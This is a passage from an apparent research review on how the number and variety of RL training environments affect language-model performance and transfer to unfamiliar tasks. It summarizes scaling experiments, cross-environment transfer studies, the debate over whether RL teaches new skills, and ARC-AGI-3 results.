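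But this reply works best for gaps that somebody has noticed. Patel's biologist has a way of learning new procedures that didn't depend on anyone listing in advance what she would need to do in her laboratory. For variety to give a model the same ability, developers must be able to build a family of tasks wide enough that most real jobs fall inside it or close to its edge. Experiments in which researchers generate both the training tasks and the test can't establish that this is possible.

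## How much performance rises as environments are added

Researchers can test how the variety of training environments affects a language model by training copies of it on different numbers of environments and giving every copy the same benchmark. He and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this kind, varying environments, tasks and rollouts separately. They also measured the effect of adding new worlds, such as repositories, separately from the effect of adding new structures, such as different tools.

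### Changing one quantity at a time

Success rates are awkward to fit with a curve because they can't exceed 100%. He and colleagues therefore convert the share of test tasks a model solves, *p*, into a loss:

$$L = -\log p$$

A model that solves 20% of the tasks has a loss of 1.61, one that solves 40% has a loss of 0.92, and a perfect model has a loss of zero. They then fit

$$L(D) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

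where *D* is the quantity they increase and α is its scaling exponent. The last term is the loss that would remain however large *D* became. The rest is the reducible loss, and it falls faster when α is larger.

The main experiments train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to solve math problems with a Python tool. Two environments count as different only if they differ in their tools, the form of their stored data, the effects of actions or the verifier's interface. For example, one Python server might keep variables between calls while another clears them.

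The number of environments rises from 8 to 256 while the amount of practice stays the same. Every run uses the same 10,240 tasks and 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, with eight rollouts per pairing. The model therefore visits each environment 32,000 times when there are 8 and 1,000 times when there are 256, so any improvement comes from variety rather than extra practice. The runs that vary the number of tasks also keep the amount of practice fixed. The runs that vary rollouts go from 1 to 32 per pairing, so those with more rollouts also use far more compute.

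The exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. They ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work that He and colleagues tried.

### New worlds and new structures

The mathematics runs contain only one world, a Python server, so their exponent of 0.41 measures the effect of structures alone. To compare structures with worlds, He and colleagues kept the total at 64 environments and changed the mix. A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of a standard bug-fixing test. Two repositories with 32 variants each gave 22.4%, four with 16 gave 25.2%, and eight with 8 gave 26.1%. When the worlds were apps instead of repositories, going from one to eight raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%.

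The exponents from these and the other runs imply very different amounts of work for the same improvement. Halving the reducible loss requires increasing a quantity by a factor of 2^(1/α):

| What increases | Exponent | Increase that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | About 5 times |
| Structures | 0.28 | About 12 times |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 13 to 18 times |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | About 545 times |
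| Random seeds within a fixed structure | 0.07 | About 20,000 times |

The last row, a check on the method, shows that adding new random seeds barely improved performance. A new seed changes an environment's content, such as its starting data, but not its tools or rules.

The benefit of adding tasks also depends on the number of environments. When a model trained in few environments, giving it more tasks barely helped, so adding thousands of tasks to one simulated shop would soon stop improving performance.

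The program that generated the structures could vary four features, with 4, 4, 3 and 8 options, so it could produce at most 384 combinations. Getting more would require designing a new feature. The number of worlds has no such limit, but He and colleagues used at most 11 repositories, 8 apps and 4 websites in these comparisons.

The bug-fixing test used unseen repositories, and every task in the app test needed at least one app the model hadn't practised on, so both used held-out environments of a familiar kind. The mathematics tests used new problems of a familiar kind. The web test reused the five training sites. The score of a model trained on four of them rose from 24.0% to 31.3%, but it would have risen even without transfer between sites, because the model had already practised on most of the sites in the test.

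### How far to trust the exponents

Some of He and colleagues' own numbers are hard to reconcile with the exponents. Before the main experiments, they trained the same model on the same kind of mathematics problems to decide where to hold each quantity while varying the others:

| What increases | From | To | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 64 | 256 | 28.1% | 31.2% |
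| Tasks | About 2,600 | About 10,200 | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Rollouts per pairing | 2 | 8 | 25.4% | 30.6% |

Here, quadrupling the rollouts helped most. Doubling the environments again, to 512, added only 0.3 points. But in the main experiments, going from 256 to 384 environments reduced the loss by about 14%, which would raise a model from 31.2% to about 36.5%.

He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, not their exact values. These preliminary runs give some reason to doubt even the order of the exponents for environments, tasks and rollouts. The advantage of worlds over structures is better supported, because it appears in the success rates on unseen repositories and apps, without any fitted curve.

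A further experiment, again on mathematics problems, supports devoting training budget to variety. He and colleagues fitted their laws to small training budgets, then predicted the best way to allocate a budget four times larger than any of these on a 14-billion-parameter model. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% and measured 51.3%. Using the same budget mainly for extra rollouts gave 42.9%.

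The main fits come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. In the mathematics runs, the exponent for environments rose slightly with model size, from 0.38 at 4 billion parameters to 0.43 at 14 billion, but the margins of error overlap. A much larger model might benefit more from varied environments, as the larger AdA network did in DeepMind's simulated world, or it might benefit less because it would already have learned much of their content in pretraining.

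Developers have also used far more worlds than these experiments did. CodeMidas, which turns existing code into training tasks, draws on 3,185 codebases, about 290 times as many as the 11 repositories here. The fits do not show that the same curve continues that far.

### What synthetic environments are worth

Since real environments are scarce, He and colleagues also measured how much a synthetic one is worth. They compared methods in which a model generates environments, tasks or rollouts, and expressed the results in terms of real ones:

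| What the model generates | Value compared with a real one | Approximate cost | Synthetic items per real one at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.66–0.71 | $3.80–$4.10 | 8.1–9.4 |
| Task | 0.51–0.57 | $0.15–$0.21 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Rollout | 0.31–0.42 | $0.02 | 1.2–1.7 |

The values in the second column apply when half the data is synthetic. At a value of 0.71, for example, 100 real environments and 100 synthetic ones are as useful as 171 real ones. Collapse means that success has fallen 5% below what the real data achieves alone.

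He and colleagues think synthetic environments last longest because they are programs. Running the generated code often exposes its faults. Checking whether a verifier can score a generated task is a weaker test, and a model's own rollouts mostly repeat what the model already does.

New structures and new tasks have similar scaling exponents when training includes several worlds, but a synthetic environment costs about 23 times as much as a synthetic task. He et al. therefore conclude that new tasks are usually better value.

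Their comparison of synthetic methods used only mathematics problems, which all share a single world, so it gives a price for new structures but doesn't show whether a model can invent a world as useful as a real repository. They estimate that a new world is the best purchase if it costs less than about $40. They suspect that a repository with working tests costs more than that, and a $20,000 copy of a website is far above the limit. But the $40 figure reflects a small research budget, and a lab that spends thousands of dollars per task on training could reasonably pay much more.

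### Two thousand tool environments

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried many more environments, 1,978 in total, with 19,822 tools. They collected descriptions of real online tools and business software, and had an AI agent search the web for data to fill matching databases. A second agent wrote and tested tools for using the databases.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of these environments and tested it on four kinds of tool use: managing a Postgres database, searching the web, making a series of function calls, and handling airline customers' requests. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. The gains were large between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, but smaller after that.

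Not all of this 20-point rise comes from the variety of environments. The score at zero environments matches the original Qwen3-8B's average on the same four tests, so it appears to come from a model with none of the new training. The later models had also learned from a stronger model's demonstrations and gone through RL, which would probably have raised their scores even with only a few environments. The increase from 10 environments upwards is better evidence of the effect of adding environments.

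Half of the rise also comes from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. That adds 10 points to the average of the four scores. A model could make such a jump by learning to run a search and read the results, without improving much at anything else.

These tests measure transfer to held-out environments at most, because the training set included many databases and online tools, and some of its nearly 2,000 environments probably resembled the tests closely. Dong and colleagues also tested the finished model on mathematics, coding and other work, but they measured the effect of the number of environments only on tool use.

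Choosing environments well may matter as much as adding more. In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues used an AI agent to find where a 14-billion-parameter model was failing and to generate practice for those weaknesses. Two rounds raised the model's Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1%. Supporters of the coverage view would recommend this approach because it finds and fills gaps.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, but over a much narrower range. Three Qwen3 models improved at multi-turn tool use as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85, with a smaller gain in the second step. One would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns, because the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25. The test used unfamiliar tools, but the models had also trained on multi-turn tool use.

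### When the benchmark resembles the training set

It can be hard to keep a benchmark separate from thousands of generated environments. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, sorted more than 30,000 software tools into over 1,000 domains and built a simulated database for each. They then trained models to imitate successful sessions in these environments, without RL. A 30-billion-parameter model improved on all three parts of τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service:

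| Domain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.8% | 70.2% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Telecom | 26.3% | 55.3% |

Fang and colleagues found that the databases and code their system generated for domains in an earlier version of this benchmark closely matched the official ones. That version covered retail and airlines, so the tests in those two domains may have been little more than held-out tasks. The largest gain was in telecom, which the earlier version didn't include, so it may reflect somewhat broader transfer. But these results compare trained models with untrained ones, so they can't show how much the number of domains contributed.

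The Chinese developer DeepSeek has disclosed more than most companies about the environments used to train a large model. By *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company was using an AI agent to build environments for general tool use. The agent gathers data for a kind of task, writes tools for using the data, and then writes a problem with a solution and a program that checks answers. It makes the problem harder step by step.

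One example task is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any hotel, restaurant or attraction, where the price of the second night's hotel determines the budget for meals. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only environments with tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
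|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

These add up to about 85,000 tasks, less than 1% of the 11 million implied by Mechanize's estimate. The synthetic environments supply about 5% of the 85,000 but probably much of the structural variety, since each category of task has its own tools.

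The finished model scored 80.3% on τ²-Bench and 35.2% on Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work in real software. DeepSeek says that RL had not included the environments or tools in these benchmarks and takes the results as evidence of generalization. The results do show competence in held-out environments, but a finished model's scores can't show how much of that competence came from the 1,827 synthetic environments rather than from pretraining, demonstrations and 80,000 other tasks.

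### The same problems under different rules

A cleaner way to test the effect of structural variety is to keep the subject and number of problems fixed while changing what the model has to do. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*. One group of models trained on 20,000 problems that all involved writing a program to match some examples. Another group trained on 5,000 of these problems plus 5,000 each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

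The models trained on four kinds of problem did better on mathematics tests, although none of the training problems was a standard mathematics question. On programming contests, they were slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The contest results favour variety, because these models had trained on only a quarter as many problems of the kind most similar to the contests.

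Models trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds also did better at mathematics than models trained on 25,000 real programming problems. Increasing the number of real problems to 81,000 brought little further improvement. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that adding tasks helps less when the environments stay the same.

Programming contests are close to what these models practised, while mathematics is a different but related domain. The study covers only four environments, so it shows that some variety helps but not how the benefit grows as hundreds more are added.

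Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and changed only the harness. They made three versions of each of five components, including the instructions, the tool names and the way the harness stores earlier steps, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained models on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions appeared equally often, and compared them with models trained on a single harness. The tasks were office-style jobs involving files, and the test used new tasks of the same kind.

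| Test harness | Trained on one harness | Trained on 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The original training harness | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Unseen combinations of the same components | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code, a separate commercial harness | 46.0% | 49.6% |

These results are for a 30-billion-parameter model. The model trained on one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed, so a substantial part of its score depended on familiar tools and instructions. Training on 18 harnesses nearly removed that loss for harnesses in the same family. It helped less with Claude Code, which Anthropic built independently.

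Some of the SWE-Gym model's gain on unseen repositories could likewise disappear under another harness. So developers who want a model that works in many companies' software have good reason to vary the harness, even if they add no new tasks.

More harnesses were not always better. With a 4-billion-parameter model and the same training budget, all 243 harnesses gave worse results than the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. Each training run had 300 steps with 16 tasks per step:

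$$\frac{300 \times 16}{243} \approx 20 \qquad\qquad \frac{300 \times 16}{18} \approx 267$$

Training used each harness about 20 times in one case and about 267 times in the other. He and colleagues' largest standard mathematics runs used each of 256 environments 1,000 times. The greater repetition may explain why they saw gains from hundreds of structures while Bai and colleagues did not.

Performance also depended on which harnesses were used. On the main benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% on unseen combinations after training on one harness, 48.8% after training on three that together included every version of every component, and 52.8% after training on the chosen 18. Training on 18 harnesses picked at random gave 47.9%, slightly less than training on the three.

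### A smooth curve without any transfer

Performance can rise steadily as environments are added even if the model learns each kind of work separately, so a steady rise doesn't show that the model is becoming more general.

Suppose work comes in many types, and the *k*-th most common type makes up a share *p*ₖ = 0.61/*k*² of it. The most common type then accounts for 61% of all tasks, the next for 15%, and so on. Each training environment teaches one type, drawn at random in proportion to how common it is. The model always succeeds at types it has practised and always fails at the others, so it has no transfer between types at all. After *N* environments, the expected share of test tasks it fails is

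$$\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k)^N \approx \frac{0.69}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The failure rate comes to 22% after 10 environments, 6.9% after 100 and 3.5% after 400. Halving the failures takes four times as many environments, which is close to the fivefold increase that He and colleagues' exponent for worlds implies. The gains shrink as environments are added because the common types come first and the remaining ones are rare. Gains also shrank in Agent-World.

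A model that does transfer could follow a similar curve. Each new environment might improve a general skill, such as recovering from an error or checking a result, by less than the one before. The sharp switch from memorizing to generalizing in the regression experiments might not show up in a benchmark score, because the score averages over many skills that could switch at different points.

A model that fixes bugs in unseen repositories has done more than memorize particular projects. But it may succeed because it has practised enough of the kinds of error message, test and programming mistake that recur across Python repositories.

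He and colleagues tested a simple form of the coverage explanation. In their generator, 16 environments were enough to cover every option for every feature, and 48 were enough to cover every pair of options. If a model only had to see each option or pair once, further environments shouldn't have helped. But success rose from 27.8% with 16 environments to 31.6% with 48 and 34.5% with 256, so the model was gaining something beyond single options and pairs. That could be a more general skill, or practice with combinations of three or four features, which 48 environments can't all include.

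## How far skills carry into domains that were not trained

If training produces a general skill, a model should improve even in environments that share no tools, rules or content with those it trained in. Researchers have tested this by training a model in one environment and evaluating it in very different ones. Scores in the training environment usually rose by tens of points, while scores elsewhere rose by a few points or fell.

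### Four environments at Meta

Liu and colleagues, working at Meta, used four text environments. WebShop is an imitation shopping site, ALFWorld a simulated home, SciWorld a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid. They trained their Llama model in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others. Before RL, the model had imitated expert sessions in SciWorld and its own sessions in ALFWorld and WebShop. These are its success rates, in percent:

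| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. In a second version without the imitation stage, four of six scores fell and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

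Liu and colleagues say that training in Sokoban generalizes to SciWorld better than training in ALFWorld does, even though ALFWorld is more realistic and its tasks resemble SciWorld's. But both lowered the SciWorld score, from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban and to 10.0% after ALFWorld. The model had also learned less in Sokoban, gaining 36 points there compared with 61 in ALFWorld. When the team doubled the Sokoban training, the gain there reached 68 points and the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld model's. The Sokoban model still scored higher on WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5%.

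Training seemed to preserve other skills best in environments that described each state in more text and whose tasks took more steps, which the team used as a measure of planning. Sokoban and SciWorld were high on both, averaging 3,114 characters and 44.0 steps, and 2,851 characters and 43.5 steps, respectively. WebShop had as much text but averaged only 33.9 steps, while ALFWorld averaged 42.0 steps but only 1,572 characters. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and the step count partly reflects how often the model fails, because every failure counts as 50 steps.

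Liu and colleagues tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall is blue, to half of the training attempts. After WebShop training, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8% and the SciWorld score from 13.8% to 15.5%. Most other improvements were smaller. Across both versions of the experiment, only one of the 15 scores outside the practised environment ended above its starting point, so the distractions mainly limited losses.

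Step-by-step reasoning often made a larger difference. An ALFWorld-trained model that reasoned before acting scored 30.5% on WebShop, while one that acted immediately scored 1.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't reason learns shortcuts that work only in the environment it was trained in. Some Sokoban scores, though, were higher without reasoning. The team turned reasoning off in both training and testing, so the comparison doesn't show at which stage reasoning mattered.

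The imitation stage also protected some skills. Sokoban training reduced the WebShop score from 38.3% to 34.0% in models that had gone through this stage, and from 34.4% to 15.0% in models that hadn't. But the imitation data didn't include Sokoban, and WebShop training reduced the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% in models that had gone through the stage, while hardly changing it in models that hadn't. This fits the coverage view, since the skills that declined least were the ones included in earlier training.

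### Five environments, alone and in sequence

Xi, Guo and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions using a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game based on Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

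Transfer within an environment was strong. After training only on WebShop's easier tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's success on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.9% it reached by training on both. Transfer between environments was much weaker:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
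| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Fifteen of the 20 scores outside the training environment rose. The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, so the gain elsewhere was about 8% as large. For the smaller model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points.

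The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. The starting model tended to paste the whole WebShop instruction into the search box, which returned many irrelevant products. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details and pick the useful parts out of the results. The worst loss was also on WebShop, where the model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which would explain the drop.

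The two studies' results differ for some of the same transfers. ALFWorld training lowered WebShop scores in Liu and colleagues' main experiment but raised them in the other study. The studies used different models, and Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained in both environments, so it probably had more WebShop skill to lose.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. Developers can therefore add environments without losing most of what a model has learned, as the coverage view requires.

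The diversity argument also requires that training in a second environment improve performance in environments the model hasn't practised. Across all 20 ordered pairs that Xi and colleagues tried, scores in the three unpractised environments rose by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. The results varied widely by pair. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised WebShop scores by 24 points, but training in TextCraft and then BabyAI lowered them by 6. Two environments may be too few, since the regression transformers learned a general method only after training on thousands of tasks.

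### Gains that shrink with distance

Surge AI sells RL environments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they transfer. It trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on office-style tasks in 27 categories, first by imitation and then by RL. Success on held-out tasks of the same kind rose by 17.3 points. The company then ran three outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Share of the 17.3-point gain |
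|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (the Tool Decathlon) | 9.6 | 55% |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 31% |
| BFCL-V4, a test of function calls | 3.5 | 20% |

These shares are only a rough measure of transfer because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. An increase from 20% to 25% removes one in 16 failures, while an increase from 80% to 85% removes one in four. The benchmarks may also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. Surge says its training set doesn't overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it calls the set "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after the benchmark with the largest gain.

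The model learned, in part, to finish its work. That habit is useful in many kinds of work, but it isn't knowledge of how to do them. The model's completion rate on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero before training to 16.5% afterwards. In one held-out task, updating a library catalogue, the original model collected the right evidence but never wrote the output file.

Other experiments also found that gains shrink as tasks become less like those used in training. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on generated problems with hidden rules. Its score rose by 0.56 on the problem families it had trained on and by 0.63 on new optimization families, but by only 0.24 on new families that changed the structure of the decision and 0.16 on those that restricted what the model could try. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), the largest transfers among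 six negotiation environments were between the two that involve haggling over a price.

Changing the harness can also hide or remove transfer. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that RL helped a model solve 12 more tasks on a terminal benchmark using its training harness. On a different terminal benchmark with a different harness, the model solved only about one more task out of 89 than before training.

The best transfer came from training a model to predict how environments respond, which is a different skill from acting well in them. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, RL on terminal data alone raised the model's prediction score by 14.2 points for terminals. Its score also rose by 11.5 points for code repositories and 11.8 for search engines, about four fifths as much, but by only 5.0 for other software tools. The improvements appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that RL was mostly strengthening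 something the model could nearly do already.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) trained a model directly to learn on the job. The model faced four tasks in a row in the same unfamiliar grid world and could use what it had learned from the earlier ones. Training raised its average reward from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth. The improvement between the first and fourth tasks grew from 0.10 to 0.31, so the model had become better at learning from experience as well as at the puzzle itself. Its scores also rose in an alchemy game and a simulated terminal, neither of which it had trained on. This comes closer than the other experiments to the ability that Patel says models lack, although four short puzzles are far simpler than a job.

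### Training on mathematics

Mathematics allows a similar test, because many developers have trained models mainly on mathematics problems. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much in other domains. Models trained by RL transferred better than those trained by imitation.

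Huan and colleagues trained models from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in two ways. Some models learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and the others learned through RL using only the final answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation with long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
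| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL on mathematics alone raised a programming score by 11 points, whereas imitation lowered it by 8. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and word choice much more than RL did, which may be why imitation damaged other skills.

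They summarize transfer with an index:

$$\text{transferability} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The index of about 80 for RL on other kinds of reasoning may overstate transfer, because a low starting score makes a relative gain very large. ACPBench accounts for about 87% of the total relative gain on the four tests in this group, and imitation raised ACPBench just as much. Some of the ACPBench gain probably reflects learning how to respond rather than how to plan, since a base model hasn't yet learned to answer questions in a fixed format.

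Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one of six domains and tested them on all six. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program does and reasoning about tables improved mostly when the models were trained on them. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining data contains plenty of mathematics, code and science, so RL in almost any domain can bring out those skills.

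Models trained only on harder mathematics problems scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range. But they scored lower on HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, with 73.1% compared with 82.3%. Models trained on all six domains did about as well in each as models that had specialized in it.

### Does RL teach new skills?

If Cheng and colleagues' explanation is right, RL in one domain can improve another without teaching the model anything new about it. Whether RL teaches at all has been in dispute since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the models they started from. They allowed each model many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@*k*. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each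 attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. RL raises its success rate on the first to 60% and lowers its success rate on the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 10% to 30%. But with 64 attempts, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the first.

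Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models solved more mathematics, programming and image-based problems when given one attempt, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

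Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, also tested physics in 20 released models whose reinforcement learning had been mostly on mathematics. Their physics scores rose by an average of 4.6 points. Of this gain, 1.7 points came from finishing within the allowed length more often, 2.6 from being right more often after finishing, and only 0.3 from problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts, after subtracting problems that moved the other way. The main physics set left out problems that one of Yang's models never solved, which limits how many new solutions could appear. But this last part of the gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four problem sets, including a larger one without that filter.

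*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through training. Some problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the model could solve fewer problems overall. On this account, RL can teach new abilities, but too much training on the same problems makes models lose others.

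Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe give the clearest evidence of new skills in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small transformer from scratch on the individual steps of an artificial puzzle, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Before RL, the model never solved the two hardest groups of problems in 1,024 attempts, but afterward it could solve them within 16. It had learned to merge several steps into one valid shortcut.

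Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per circuit, the RL-trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits from groups that the starting model could rarely solve even with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

These problems were hard because the ordinary solution was too long for the permitted output. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved many of them the ordinary way, so part of the gain resembles Yang's "finishing". But the shortcuts worked on new circuits, and the starting model almost never produced them. In the puzzle, models reliably discovered shortcuts during RL only if their pretraining data had included several simplifying steps in a row. The same proportion of isolated steps wasn't enough.

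Agents may have more room to learn new skills because they can gather information as they work. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching. Some test questions needed two searches in sequence, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the model could solve 77 out of 100 of these before training and 81 after RL, but only 73 after imitation training on the same questions. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original model couldn't, and failed one that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The model's score on mathematics, which it hadn't practised, stayed at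 84 out of 100.

### Why the dispute matters for diversity

If RL only brings out existing skills, adding environments can make a model more reliable at what pretraining prepared it for, but can't teach it much else. Transfer would be greatest in subjects that are common on the web, such as mathematics and programming, as Cheng and colleagues found. It would be weakest for unpublished procedures, such as one laboratory's way of preparing slides, where developers need it most.

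Diverse environments are much more useful if RL can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately, and RL then taught it to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)). A model with 100 skills can use two different skills in sequence in 9,900 ways, so environments that taught the separate skills and the habit of combining them could prepare it for far more tasks than it had practised. Unfamiliar work may still require a skill that the model lacks.

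Making existing skills more reliable could also be enough to automate a great deal of work. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time:

$$0.90^{20} \approx 0.12 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The second model has learned nothing new by Yue and colleagues' measure, because the first could also finish the job in a few dozen attempts. If the job had 200 steps, however, the first model would succeed less than once in a billion attempts and the second about 13% of the time, so the same improvement would count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL creates complex skills by making their parts more reliable.

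Whether training teaches a model new skills or elicits ones it already has matters less for long jobs made of familiar steps. Varied environments could help with many such jobs by training the model to check its work, recover from errors and finish. They would help much less with a job that contains even one step the model can't do, unless it can learn that step from the instructions, the software or a colleague while it works.

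## How the strongest models do on unfamiliar tasks

Leading developers keep their training mixes secret, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are new to a frontier model. They can still learn something from tests with hidden contents, and from the rare cases where a developer discloses what it left out of training.

### Games without instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether an AI system can learn as it goes. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player knows which actions are available but has to discover what they do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require basic ideas about things like objects and movement, but no specialist knowledge.

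About 500 members of the public tried the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person had only one attempt at a game and that at least two people beat each game. Scores depend on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player needs. The number of actions on each level is compared with the median among the people who completed it.

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a standard score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

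| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | – |

In the standard harness, a model's only memory is the notes it writes. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own way of managing memory, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

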